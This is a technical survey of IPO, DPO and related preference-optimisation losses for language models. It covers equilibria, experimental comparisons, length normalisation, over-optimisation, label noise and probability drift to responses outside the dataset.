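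In the general IPO loss of Horwitz and colleagues, the opponent determines which policy training converges to, and the distribution of the pairs affects only the updates along the way. IPO-MD uses the mixture both as the opponent and to generate the pairs. Nash-MD-PG also uses the mixture as the opponent, but the responses whose probabilities it updates come from the current policy.

### Which policy is the equilibrium

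The fixed point of IPO-MD is generally not the regularised equilibrium at strength τ, but its mixture with the reference is an equilibrium at a higher strength. Raise the fixed-point condition to the power 1 − β, multiply by πref(y)^β, and the result is

m(y) ∝ πref(y) exp((1 − β) p(y ≻ m)/τ).

This is the equilibrium condition for m with τ replaced by τ/(1 − β). The regularization strength is about 14% higher than τ at β = 0.125 and four times τ at β = 0.75.

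Engineers normally deploy the trained policy, not the mixture. The table shows the trained policy at its fixed point for the three rater groups from the previous section (45%, 30% and 25%), with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| 0.125 | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| 1 (IPO against the reference) | 49% | 35% | 15% |

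Here a mixing weight of 0.125 barely changes the solution, but a weight of 0.5 noticeably lowers the probability of c. The main strength of c is that it beats a, and the equilibrium gives a more probability than the reference does. So c wins more often against the equilibrium than against a mixture that leans towards the reference.

### Sampling the mixture one token at a time

IPO-MD samples from the mixture by averaging the two models' logits at each token, as Nash-MD-PG does. This is an approximation because it normalizes the probabilities at every token, whereas the exact mixture normalizes them once, over whole responses.

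A two-token example shows the effect. Suppose both models start with token A or token B with equal probability. After A, their next-token probabilities are identical. After B, the policy gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference gives them 10% and 90%. At β = 0.5, the exact mixture starts with B 37.5% of the time, because geometric averaging reduces the total weight of sequences on which the models disagree. The token-by-token version starts with B 50% of the time, because its first-token probabilities don't depend on later disagreement.

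So the shortcut oversamples openings that lead to disagreement, compared with the exact mixture. At β = 0.125 the exact figure for B is 45%, so the error is much smaller at the low weights that experiments tend to use. IPO still works with the approximate samples, because any distribution can supply two independent responses. But the training target is then a best response to the approximate mixture, and the result about strength τ/(1 − β) no longer holds exactly.

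IPO-MD has since been used in safety training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first circulated in December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues trained one model to write attacks and another to resist them. One version of their method used the IPO-MD loss with a moving average of each model in place of the geometric mixture.

### Online DPO has a different target

Since the change from offline to online concerns only the data, it is natural to ask whether online DPO also finds the equilibrium. With separate logits, the expected gradient of the online DPO loss is zero when, for every response y,

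Σ π(y') [ p(y ≻ y') − σ(τh(y, y')) ] = 0,

where the sum runs over all y'. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the solution of the two-stage method makes σ(τh(y, y')) equal to p(y ≻ y') for every pair. Each bracket is then zero, whatever distribution the pairs come from. Fresh samples therefore leave DPO's target where it was. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) takes this target as given and studies how quickly different samplers reach it.

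With only two responses, DPO and IPO each produce the same gap on fresh samples as they do offline. The gap is log(p/(1 − p))/τ for DPO and (p − 1/2)/τ for IPO, and the IPO gap is also the gap at equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues proved that the DPO and IPO gaps are equal only at p = 0.5.

As in the offline case, much of this difference comes from the scale of τ. For small x, σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4. Substituting this approximation into the condition for online DPO gives the equilibrium condition with τ/4 in place of τ. So when all preferences are fairly mild, online DPO with τ = 4 settles close to the Nash equilibrium for τ = 1, even if the preferences form a cycle. The two solutions differ substantially only when some preferences are strong.

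### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summarisation, using much the same models as the 2023 Nash-MD experiment. The policy was a T5X model with 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models, with 3 billion parameters each, were again trained on the TL;DR comparisons. The baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning, used the reward model. They trained the policy on prompts from XSum, a set of news articles. Each run lasted up to 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

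PaLM 2 judged the results. For every method except the baseline, the researchers chose the settings and the checkpoint that did best against a fixed baseline policy, then retrained with three random seeds. They compared each seed of one method with each seed of the other on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the average win rate over these nine comparisons, with the standard deviation in brackets. SLiC is a loss similar to DPO's, but it stops widening the gap between the two responses in a pair once τh reaches 1.

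| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 0.515 (0.024) | – |
| Online DPO | 0.608 (0.038) | 0.600 (0.028) |
| Online SLiC | 0.608 (0.025) | 0.594 (0.020) |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.621 (0.030) | 0.608 (0.026) |
| Reward-based training | 0.791 (0.012) | 0.778 (0.004) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed about equally well, and clearly better than the other methods. The comparison with reward-based training is the least fair, because the researchers chose that baseline's τ by how well it did against the supervised model after 10,000 steps, then chose every other method's settings by how well they did against that baseline.

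The online versions also did much better than the offline ones. Calandriello and colleagues point out that their setup strongly favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries and learn from them.

### Why the scores differ

Online IPO could beat Nash-MD-PG despite their equivalence because no two methods in the table have equal expected gradients. The equivalence requires Nash-MD-PG to use β = 0 and the same τ as online IPO. The Nash-MD-PG run instead used β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, while online IPO used τ = 1 and a learning rate more than three times as high. The value 0.008 comes from the 2023 Nash-MD experiment and lies outside the range of 0.1 to 10 that the paper describes searching. IPO-MD used the same mixing weight β as Nash-MD-PG but had τ = 1, so their fixed points also differed.

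Lower variance can explain at most part of the lead, because DPO and SLiC also update both responses in a pair, yet they were almost level with Nash-MD-PG, at 0.520 and 0.521.

DPO's overfitting problem doesn't explain IPO's lead over it either. DPO trained here on the preference model's probabilities instead of single labels, so its target gap was finite for any pair on which the model was less than certain. DPO did best at τ = 5 and IPO at τ = 1, roughly the factor of four that the scale argument predicts. At those settings, the target gaps were close for a pair that the preference model scores at 80% (0.28 for DPO and 0.30 for IPO), but they differed for a pair at 99% (0.92 and 0.49). The experiment covered only five values of τ, and the nearest alternatives to 5 were 1 and 10, so a finer search might have narrowed IPO's lead.

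IPO and DPO scored about the same at low values of τ, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ rose. The paper presents this as evidence that IPO regularises more strongly. That is true at equal τ, but DPO would show much of the same decline with a τ four times as large.

The size of the wins also raises doubts about whether online IPO reached its equilibrium. At τ = 1, the equilibrium can change the supervised model's odds between two summaries by a factor of at most 2.7, so its win rate against any opponent can exceed the supervised model's by at most 24.5 percentage points. Online IPO beat the reward-based policy 79.1% of the time. The exact equilibrium could do that only if the supervised model beat the reward-based policy at least 54.6% of the time. This is hard to believe, because in the 2023 experiment, policies that drew with the reward-based baseline beat the supervised model about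 98% of the time. Either training left the policy well away from the τ = 1 equilibrium, or the evaluation magnified small differences, for example by sampling at a low temperature.

This weakens the paper's conclusion that online IPO and IPO-MD did best because they are closer to a Nash optimum. No policy in the table beats either of them by a clear margin, as one would expect near an equilibrium, but five opponents are a small sample of the policies that might beat them. A better test would train a new policy to beat each of the two and measure how often it wins.

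*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* later removed one of the differences in tuning by comparing several methods at the same τ of 0.1, on Gemma-2-2B with prompts from a safety dataset. Online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG in 61% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the checkpoints, almost the same margin as in the summarisation test. Nash-MD-PG still used a mixing weight of 0.125 and ran on a different code base. The preference model that had guided the training also judged the outputs, so the result shows which method optimised that model better and is only weak evidence about human preferences.

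The same experiment also shows that the choice of pairs can matter. A variant of online IPO kept the current policy as the opponent but drew the pairs from a much more varied distribution, sampling at a temperature of 2 from the ten most likely tokens at each step. It beat standard online IPO 58% to 59% of the time. In theory both versions have the same equilibrium, so the difference must come from how training approaches it. Standard online IPO rarely samples responses that its policy has made unlikely, so it is slow to correct them.

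Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model on one task, and they name a general conversational assistant with more than 100 billion parameters as the next step. Summarisation may also be a poor test of the benefits of an equilibrium. If most raters agree on what makes a good summary, preference cycles will be rare, and a policy that maximises a reward will produce much the same summaries as an equilibrium policy.

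## 2024 to 2026: tests of IPO on language models

Most people who train with IPO use it offline, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it. Its main attraction in that setting is protection against overfitting, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their evidence for this on examples with three responses. Tests on language models became easy once Hugging Face added the loss to TRL, its open-source training library. In the release note, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*, Hugging Face promised "better generalization" than DPO.

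### The Hugging Face comparison

In January 2024 a Hugging Face team compared DPO, IPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) can learn from single responses marked good or bad, but the team gave it the same pairs as the others. They trained the supervised version of Zephyr on the UltraFeedback dataset and OpenHermes-2.5 on a smaller set of pairs from Intel. Both models have 7 billion parameters. For each model and loss, the team tried ten values of τ between 0.01 and 0.9. They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

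The first IPO results came from a faulty loss in TRL, which summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. The inventors of IPO told the team that the loss should average them instead. After the fix and a second round of training, IPO scored about the same as DPO, and both beat KTO.

A tie on MT-Bench doesn't show whether either loss had overfitted. *All Knowledge You Need about DPO and its Variants* has the same limitation. It used MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and reported that IPO and KTO performed comparably well without the usual supervised fine-tuning first.

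### What averaging does to the target

The derivation of IPO calls for the sum. π(y) is the probability of a whole response, and its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Averaging replaces the log-ratio gap with

h_avg = (1/|yw|) log(π(yw)/πref(yw)) − (1/|yl|) log(π(yl)/πref(yl)),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The loss still pulls this quantity towards 1/(2τ), but the target is now an amount per token.

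Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and τ = 0.1, so the target is 5. With sums, the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^5, or 148, which is about 5% per token. With averages, it has to shift them by a factor of 148 per token, or e^500 in all. The averaged loss would need τ = 10 to produce the same shift as the summed loss.

A target of 5 per token is mostly unreachable. If the reference policy gives the winner's tokens a typical probability of 37%, training can raise their average log-probability by at most 1, because no probability exceeds 1. The other 4 would have to come from lowering the loser's average log-probability, making each of its tokens about 55 times less likely.

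For Zephyr, all three losses scored best at τ = 0.01, where the averaged IPO target is 50 per token, far beyond what any usable policy reaches. Over the gaps a model can reach, (h_avg − 50)² is almost a straight line, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart with nearly constant force. The learning rate and the number of steps must therefore have limited the policy, and the finite target can't explain why IPO was competitive in that run. The summed version had the opposite problem, because its targets over the same grid ran from 50 down to 0.56 for the whole response, and the lower ones hardly change a model that writes several hundred tokens.

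Averaging over tokens does remove a bias towards length. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the summed gap between a 200-token winning response and a 50-token losing one grows by 1.5, while the averaged gap stays the same.

*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024), co-written by IPO's first author, provides a derivation for this averaging. It replaces each policy with one proportional to π(y)^(1/|y|). The normalising constant cancels, so the log-ratio gap between the new policies is exactly h_avg, and IPO's theory applies to the averaged policy. However, the model still samples its answers from the original policy, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

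Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still describes one of its trainers as computing the IPO loss on length-normalised log-probabilities, whereas code that follows the original formula sums them. So "IPO with τ = 0.1" can mean very different amounts of regularisation in two papers, and a poor score for IPO at a single τ is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### One family of losses

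*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts DPO, IPO and SLiC into one framework. Six of IPO's seven authors worked on the paper. It treats each comparison as a classification problem, in which the model predicts which response won, and borrows loss functions from research on classifiers. Every loss has the form f(bh), where h is the log-ratio gap between winner and loser and b is a coefficient that sets regularisation strength.

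| Method | Loss | What happens as h grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + exp(−bh)) | keeps falling |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − bh) | stops falling at h = 1/b |
| IPO (squared) | (bh − 1)² | falls until h = 1/b, then rises |

For DPO, b is simply τ. For IPO the target 1/b has to equal 1/(2τ), so b = 2τ. Tang and colleagues added three losses that nobody had used for preferences. The most informative is the truncated squared loss, which matches IPO up to the target and is zero beyond it, so it never pulls back a pair that has gone too far. The other two, the exponential and Savage losses, keep falling as DPO's does. (They present the family as convex, though the Savage loss isn't.)

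On IPO's three-response dataset, where a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, policies trained at b = 1 with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses ended up always choosing a. The squared, truncated squared and hinge losses kept the policy closer to the reference. In this example, any loss that stops falling at a finite gap therefore gives the same protection as IPO, whether or not it uses the squared loss or average win rates.

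Near the start of training, when h is small, the smooth losses in the family all look like IPO. Expanding f around zero gives

f(bh) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) b h + ½ f''(0) b² h².

The middle term rewards widening the gap, and the last term penalises any gap. This approximation has its minimum at h = |f'(0)| / (f''(0) b), which is 1/b for the squared loss and 2/b for the logistic loss. DPO with coefficient b therefore starts out like IPO with coefficient b/2. In terms of τ, this is the same factor of four as in the two-response case.

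Like IPO's regression, this expansion penalises squared gaps on pairs from the dataset instead of penalising the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues showed that the gradient of the KL divergence equals, up to a constant factor, the average gradient of the same squared gap over fresh pairs from the current policy. They also built a one-parameter example in which the offline penalty has several local minima far from the reference policy, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty without reducing the divergence.

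On a summarisation task, the divergence and the penalty rose together when b was large, but not when b was small and the policy moved quickly. Tang and colleagues say the divergence varied by an order of magnitude more than the penalty within the well-behaved region. But in the ranges they report, the divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2, so both grew about a hundredfold, and the divergence was about ten times the penalty throughout.

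### The same peak for every loss

To test the losses fairly against known preferences, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters. They used it to relabel the TL;DR summarisation data and, later, to evaluate the results. They trained much smaller T5X policies on the relabelled data with each of the six losses, over a range of b and two learning rates, and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. They compared each checkpoint with a policy trained with online IPO on the preference model itself.

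For every loss, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. At a given distance from the reference model, IPO's squared loss did not produce better policies than DPO's logistic loss.

The squared and truncated squared losses performed best at b ≈ 1 (τ ≈ 0.5 for IPO), and most of the others at b ≈ 10 (τ ≈ 10 for DPO). These values are rough, since the paper elsewhere puts the logistic loss's best b at about 1. At a large fixed b, the squared and truncated squared losses produced the smallest divergence. At a small b, where the penalty is weak, the six losses hardly differed.

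For DPO, the small-gap expansion correctly predicts the direction of the difference in b but not its size, which it puts at a factor of two. It also predicts that the exponential loss should need the same b as the squared loss, because both have their approximate minimum at 1/b. How a loss behaves at large gaps evidently matters too. The truncated squared loss behaved almost exactly like IPO, so the pull on pairs that have overshot their target, which looks like IPO's oddest feature in theory, made little difference here.

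A second experiment used the original human labels for training, and PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries against those of the supervised model. Every loss now did best with b between 0.1 and 1, and at b = 0.1 they all performed about equally well. Between these two versions of the same task, the best coefficient for a loss fell by up to a factor of 100, so a value of τ from one paper may not carry over to another.

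The experiments support putting effort into tuning τ rather than choosing a loss. But the curves pool checkpoints from all stages of training, so they compare the best each loss can do if training stops at the right point. They would not show the practical advantage of a loss that stays near its peak for longer.

### Over-optimisation within a single epoch

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined over-optimisation over the whole course of training. This is an old problem in RLHF, where a policy can keep raising its score from the reward model while its answers get worse. DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether they would have the same problem.

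They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, with each of the three losses and seven values of b. Each run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones on 256 held-out prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

For all three losses, quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1B model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better. IPO "seems to be less prone" to this over-optimisation, in the paper's words, and usually ended at a lower divergence for the same b. At 6.9B it showed little or none.

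This is the best early evidence for IPO, but part of it comes from how b is scaled. At equal b, IPO starts with twice DPO's regularisation, so lower divergence is expected. The clean result at 6.9B may mean only that none of the seven settings moved the model far enough to damage it. Tang and colleagues found that IPO policies did deteriorate once they had moved far enough.

SLiC's loss stops widening the gap at a finite target, as IPO's does, yet SLiC behaved like DPO. This complicates the usual explanation, because if a finite target were enough, SLiC should have resembled IPO. One possible reason is that the hinge loss's gradient with respect to the gap stays constant until a pair reaches its target, while the squared loss's gradient shrinks as the pair approaches it. That would also fit Tang and colleagues' result for the truncated squared loss, whose gradient shrinks in the same way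 and which controlled the divergence about as well as IPO.

Runs with weak regularisation did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 180 steps, and then got worse. By then the model had seen each training comparison at most once. The timing of the decline matters most for the original argument for IPO, which concerns a model that fits the same few labels over and over. A model that gets worse before any comparison repeats must be failing in another way, by carrying something it learned from one prompt over to the next.

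One possible cause of the decline is response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio, and found a stronger link in smaller models and in runs with a tight KL budget. Correcting for length changed the curves for the 2.8B model but did not stop the decline. Another possible cause is that probability shifts to responses outside the dataset, which none of the three losses constrains.

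They also fitted a formula from earlier research on RLHF. In this formula, the win rate is roughly d(u − v log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and u and v are constants, so it peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit just as well, so the data don't show that this formula is the right one.

An engineer can't find the peak from the usual training statistics. Within each model size, the win rate had no visible relation to the loss or to the share of pairs for which the log-ratio gap favoured the preferred response. A fall in the probability of preferred responses wasn't a reliable warning either, because win rates at first improved as that probability fell.

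### Ranking accuracy

If these methods overfitted in the way the two-response argument describes, a trained model should at least rank its training pairs correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested a similar prediction. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. This is stricter than requiring a positive log-ratio gap, which shows only that the preferred response has become more likely relative to the other since training began.

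Public models tuned with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The paper also calculated the score a perfect optimiser would achieve on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human judgements for each pair. That score depends on τ, so the table gives the median over a range of τ values.

| Model | Actual, summed | Ideal, summed | Actual, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
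| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The summed scores fall below one half partly because raters tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Averaging over tokens removes most of this length effect, and the models then do only slightly better than chance.

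The paper's explanation is that the reference models started with most of the rankings wrong, and DPO rarely reverses a ranking. Training can reduce the DPO loss slightly by widening the gap between two responses that the model already ranks correctly.

So these models had underfitted the rankings, which is nearly the opposite of the fault that IPO was meant to fix. DPO's missing minimum can still do harm, depending on how long and how hard one trains. In the long runs by Xu and colleagues, DPO's average margins reached the hundreds, enough to reverse almost any ranking by the reference policy. None of the four models in the table was trained with IPO, whose limited target would make reversals even harder. High ranking accuracy isn't clearly desirable either. It rose with the win rate early in training, but once the model had moved far from the reference policy, one rose as the other fell.

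### Curvature and collapse

The clearest result in IPO's favour comes from *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025), which studies how far a policy can be from the ideal one when its loss is slightly above the minimum.

Their argument has three steps.

1. Suppose the policy's average loss is ε above the minimum. If the loss curves upwards with curvature at least c, then errors in the log-ratio gap are expensive, and their average square can be no more than about 2ε/c. If the loss is nearly flat, large errors cost almost nothing and can go unnoticed.
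2. This limits the errors only on responses from the dataset. A coverage constant C converts it into a limit on the responses that the ideal policy would produce.
3. Small errors on those responses keep the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the trained one small. The final bound gets worse as ε or C grows and better as c grows.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss, b²σ(bh)σ(−bh), shrinks exponentially as the gap h widens. DPO keeps widening the gap, so it moves into the region where its loss is least informative about whether the policy is right.

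However, the theorem measures each loss against its own ideal. DPO's ideal requires Bradley-Terry preferences, while IPO's requires every preference probability to equal one half plus a difference between two scores, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic. A tighter bound on the distance to a worse ideal would be no advantage, so the conclusion depends largely on the experiment.

They trained a T5 model of 770 million parameters on TL;DR and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with the starting model's. The models trained with DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked at 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO peaked at about the same time and stayed near that level. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell sharply under DPO but only mildly under IPO. Some of the fall under DPO is normal, because it usually widens the gap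 between the two by making the rejected response less likely, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

By the end of training, the average gap was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The paper lists the matching curvatures as 0.00066 and 2.0 with respect to bh, but the theorem uses curvature with respect to h. At the reported settings (b = 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO), those curvatures are about 0.0000066 and 0.5, so the contrast is larger than the paper's figures suggest. If IPO's average gap comes from the run at b = 0.5, it was also more than twice its target of 2, so even the squared loss didn't keep typical pairs at the gap the theory predicts.

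Unequal regularisation doesn't fully explain the result. Agarwal and colleagues tested DPO at b = 1, the natural counterpart of IPO at b = 0.5, but DPO did best at b = 0.1. They did not test values above 1, however, and Tang and colleagues had found good DPO policies at around 10.

The two studies can be reconciled. Stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse and kept most of the improvement, and Tang and colleagues' pooled curves in effect compare the losses as if training with each could be stopped at a chosen point. IPO's advantage is that training for too long is less risky. This helps in practice because the training statistics don't show when to stop, and judging fresh samples takes time and money.

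### Letting the reference policy move

IPO limits how far the policy can move from a fixed reference. Trust-region versions of DPO, IPO and KTO, presented at a conference in 2025, instead move the reference toward the policy being trained, while the dataset stays the same. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. The soft version moves the reference model's weights a small fraction of the way toward the current policy's weights after each step.

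For IPO, the effect on the optimum is simple to work out if every response has its own adjustable probability and training converges between hard updates. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ). The second starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds the policy is

π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(k p(y ≻ μ)/τ),

where πref is the original reference. This is ordinary IPO with τ/k in place of τ, so ten rounds at τ = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at τ = 0.1. The fixed limit on the distance from the starting model is gone, and the number of updates has become part of the regularisation strength.

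In the method's original paper, Llama 3 models trained with a moving reference scored better on chat benchmarks than those trained with a fixed one. A stricter test would compare the method with ordinary IPO at a correspondingly smaller τ, since the derivation implies that both have the same solution. If the moving reference still did better, the gain would have to come from how training approaches that solution. This could well matter in practice, because real runs don't converge between reference updates and real networks share their parameters.

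### Noisy labels

Random errors in the labels change IPO's optimum in the same way as raising τ. If each label has a chance ε of being flipped, an average win rate of p becomes (1 − 2ε)p + ε, so every difference between two win rates shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. With 20% of the labels flipped, IPO's optimum at τ = 0.1 is the one that clean labels would give at τ = 0.167. The ranking of responses by win rate doesn't change, and an engineer who knows the error rate can correct for the errors by multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε.

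DPO has no such correction, because flips shrink strong preferences more than mild ones. Flipping 10% of labels reduces the log-odds of a 60% preference to 80% of their original value, and those of a 99% preference to 46%. Robust DPO corrects for flips by combining the losses for the recorded label and the opposite one, with weights (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε), so that the average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. But this brings back DPO's infinite target for a response that would always win with clean labels.

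Errors that depend on the content, such as a liking for long answers, don't cancel in this way for any of the three losses.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested DPO, IPO and robust DPO on labels from small models. They trained an annotator of 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and used it to label the rest. Next, they trained larger models from the same families, OPT and Qwen, on those labels for five epochs. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the supervised model's.

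On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, training on the 30% of pairs about which the annotator was most confident beat training on the human labels for all of them. Afzali and colleagues therefore weighted each pair's loss by

2(σ(difference between the annotator's two scores) − ½),

which is about 0.76 for a score difference of 2 and 0.10 for a difference of 0.2. They report that the weighting helped across loss functions and model families, though each result comes from a single run. (The weighted IPO loss appears in the paper with a minus sign in front, presumably a misprint, because minimising it would drive the gaps away from their target.)

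In IPO, such a weight leaves each pair's target at 1/(2τ). It only affects which pairs the network fits more closely when it can't fit them all. Changing the target requires a different kind of method, such as ODPO, which *AMaPO* (2025) describes as setting each pair's margin from the difference between two reward scores.

Labels from a small model also make it more relevant that DPO's loss has no finite minimum when the labels are consistent. The annotator gives each response one score and always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so its labels lack the contradictions that limit DPO's gaps on human data, and five epochs give the gaps time to grow. This would be a good setting to look for IPO's advantage, but that would require measuring the gaps and the win rate throughout training, not just a final score against the supervised model.

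### A more direct test

The original claim was about fitting a few labels too closely, which win rates measure only indirectly. Most of these experiments used the TL;DR dataset, which mostly has one label per pair, so it can't be used to tell whether a policy's gap is larger than the raters' real preference justifies.

With a dataset that has many judgements per pair, one could check this directly by training on a single label from each pair, holding back the others, and comparing the final gap with the optimum for the full vote. If DPO overshoots mainly on pairs whose single label went against the majority, it has the fault Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described, and IPO should reduce it. If DPO overshoots equally on pairs whose label was right, the policy is moving too far in general, and a larger τ or an earlier stop should help DPO about as much as changing the loss. The decline within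 a quarter of an epoch in Rafailov and colleagues' runs points to the second explanation, at least for summarisation.

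## 2024 to 2026: what a fixed set of comparisons cannot determine

Offline training can make a model worse during the first pass through the data, possibly because probability moves to responses outside the dataset. DPO, IPO and related losses allow this shift because they depend only on log-ratio gaps between recorded responses. A fixed dataset also may not be enough to determine a Nash equilibrium, even if it includes every response that the equilibrium policy would give.

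### Many policies with the same loss

In the example that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use to show that IPO's minimum need not be unique, the reference policy gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each, but μ produces only a and b, half the time each. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a to b and τ = 1. The best gap is 0.3, so a should be 1.35 times as likely as b. All of these policies achieve that, so they all have the lowest possible loss:

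| Policy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives c | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0 |
| Leaves the logit of c alone | 0.384 | 0.285 | 0.331 |
| Almost always gives c | 0.0115 | 0.0085 | 0.98 |

IPO's objective does have a single best policy here, but finding it requires the average win rate of c. If c beats a response from μ 90% of the time, the best policy gives c a probability of 0.42. If c wins 10% of the time, that probability is 0.25. The dataset has no comparison involving c, so even unlimited labels on a and b would not reveal its win rate.

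If each response has its own logit, gradient descent from the reference policy never changes the logit of c and gives the middle row of the table. In a language model, the parameters that separate a from b also affect c, so the final probability of c depends on the network and the optimiser.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) showed that IPO depends more on which pairs are recorded as the number of responses grows. If a dataset ranks ten responses but compares only neighbours in the ranking, IPO separates the first from the last by nine times the target gap. If the dataset compares every pair, the separation is 1.8 times the target gap.

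### How probability can leave both responses

Fisch and colleagues also studied DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. They proved that, for any τ, a policy minimises the loss exactly when every losing response has zero probability and every winning response has some positive probability. A winning response can therefore have a probability of one in a billion, with nearly all the remaining probability on text that no rater has seen.

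They proved this only for DPO. For IPO, their analysis of a single pair gives a finite target for the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. A weaker version of the problem remains, as in the student's email example. The reference policy gives the apology a probability of 2%, the rude answer 4%, and everything else 94%. At τ = 1, one label preferring the apology requires it to be 0.82 times as likely as the rude answer. Probabilities of 2.7% and 3.3% meet this target, but so do 0.0027% and 0.0033%. IPO therefore does not force the loser's probability to zero, but it allows both probabilities to become negligible.

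The KL penalty in the original objective would depend on where the probability went. Moving it to other sensible answers would increase the penalty only slightly, since the reference policy already makes them likely, while moving it to one string of gibberish would increase the penalty greatly. A loss computed only on recorded pairs is the same in both cases.

### When training itself causes the drift

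Bad minimisers exist, but training may not reach them, so Fisch and colleagues analysed a simple model that draws every word independently from the same distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is "I", "am", "sorry" and "busy", all equally likely at first, and each response has three words. A rater prefers "I am sorry" to "I am busy".

The words "I" and "am" cancel in the log-ratio gap, so both DPO and IPO raise the logit of "sorry" by as much as they lower that of "busy". This also makes "sorry sorry sorry" more likely. The table gives the probabilities at each loss's optimum.

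| Policy | "I am sorry" | "I am busy" | "sorry sorry sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.003% | 62% |
| DPO, any τ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

IPO's finite target limits the damage at τ = 1 but not at τ = 0.1. The probability of "I am sorry" peaks at 2.2% when the gap is 1.39 and falls if the gap widens further. IPO's target exceeds 1.39 whenever τ is below about 0.36.

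For DPO, Fisch and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the winner's probability falls throughout training. The bound starts at 1, so the probability itself can rise while the bound falls, as it does from the first step of training in this example. Unlike the model in the example, real language models choose each word based on the previous ones, so they can learn to write "sorry" once and stop. The example still shows how training on a correct label can raise the probability of a response that nobody has judged, when responses share parameters.

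### Anchoring the policy outside the dataset

One remedy is to add the reverse of the usual divergence, KL(πref ‖ π), to the loss. This penalty is an average over responses from the reference policy, and it grows when training makes responses that are common under that policy much less likely. If the trained policy put 99% of its probability on gibberish and cut the probability of every other response a hundredfold, the penalty would be about 4.6. Estimating it requires samples from the reference policy, but no labels and no samples from the policy being trained.

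Fisch and colleagues arrived at this term through pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. They took a set of reward models that were plausible given the data and maximised the smallest improvement over the reference policy that any of them predicted, minus the usual KL penalty. Each reward model has its own optimal policy, and they proved that the pessimistic solution is whichever of these policies has the lowest KL(πref ‖ π).

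In their tests on biased summarisation data, all three methods that learned from explicit reward models beat both DPO and IPO when shorter summaries won at least half of the 30,000 comparisons. The best of the three used five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. Adding the reverse KL term to DPO without a reward model gave no such advantage, so the reward models appear to have mattered more than the KL term.

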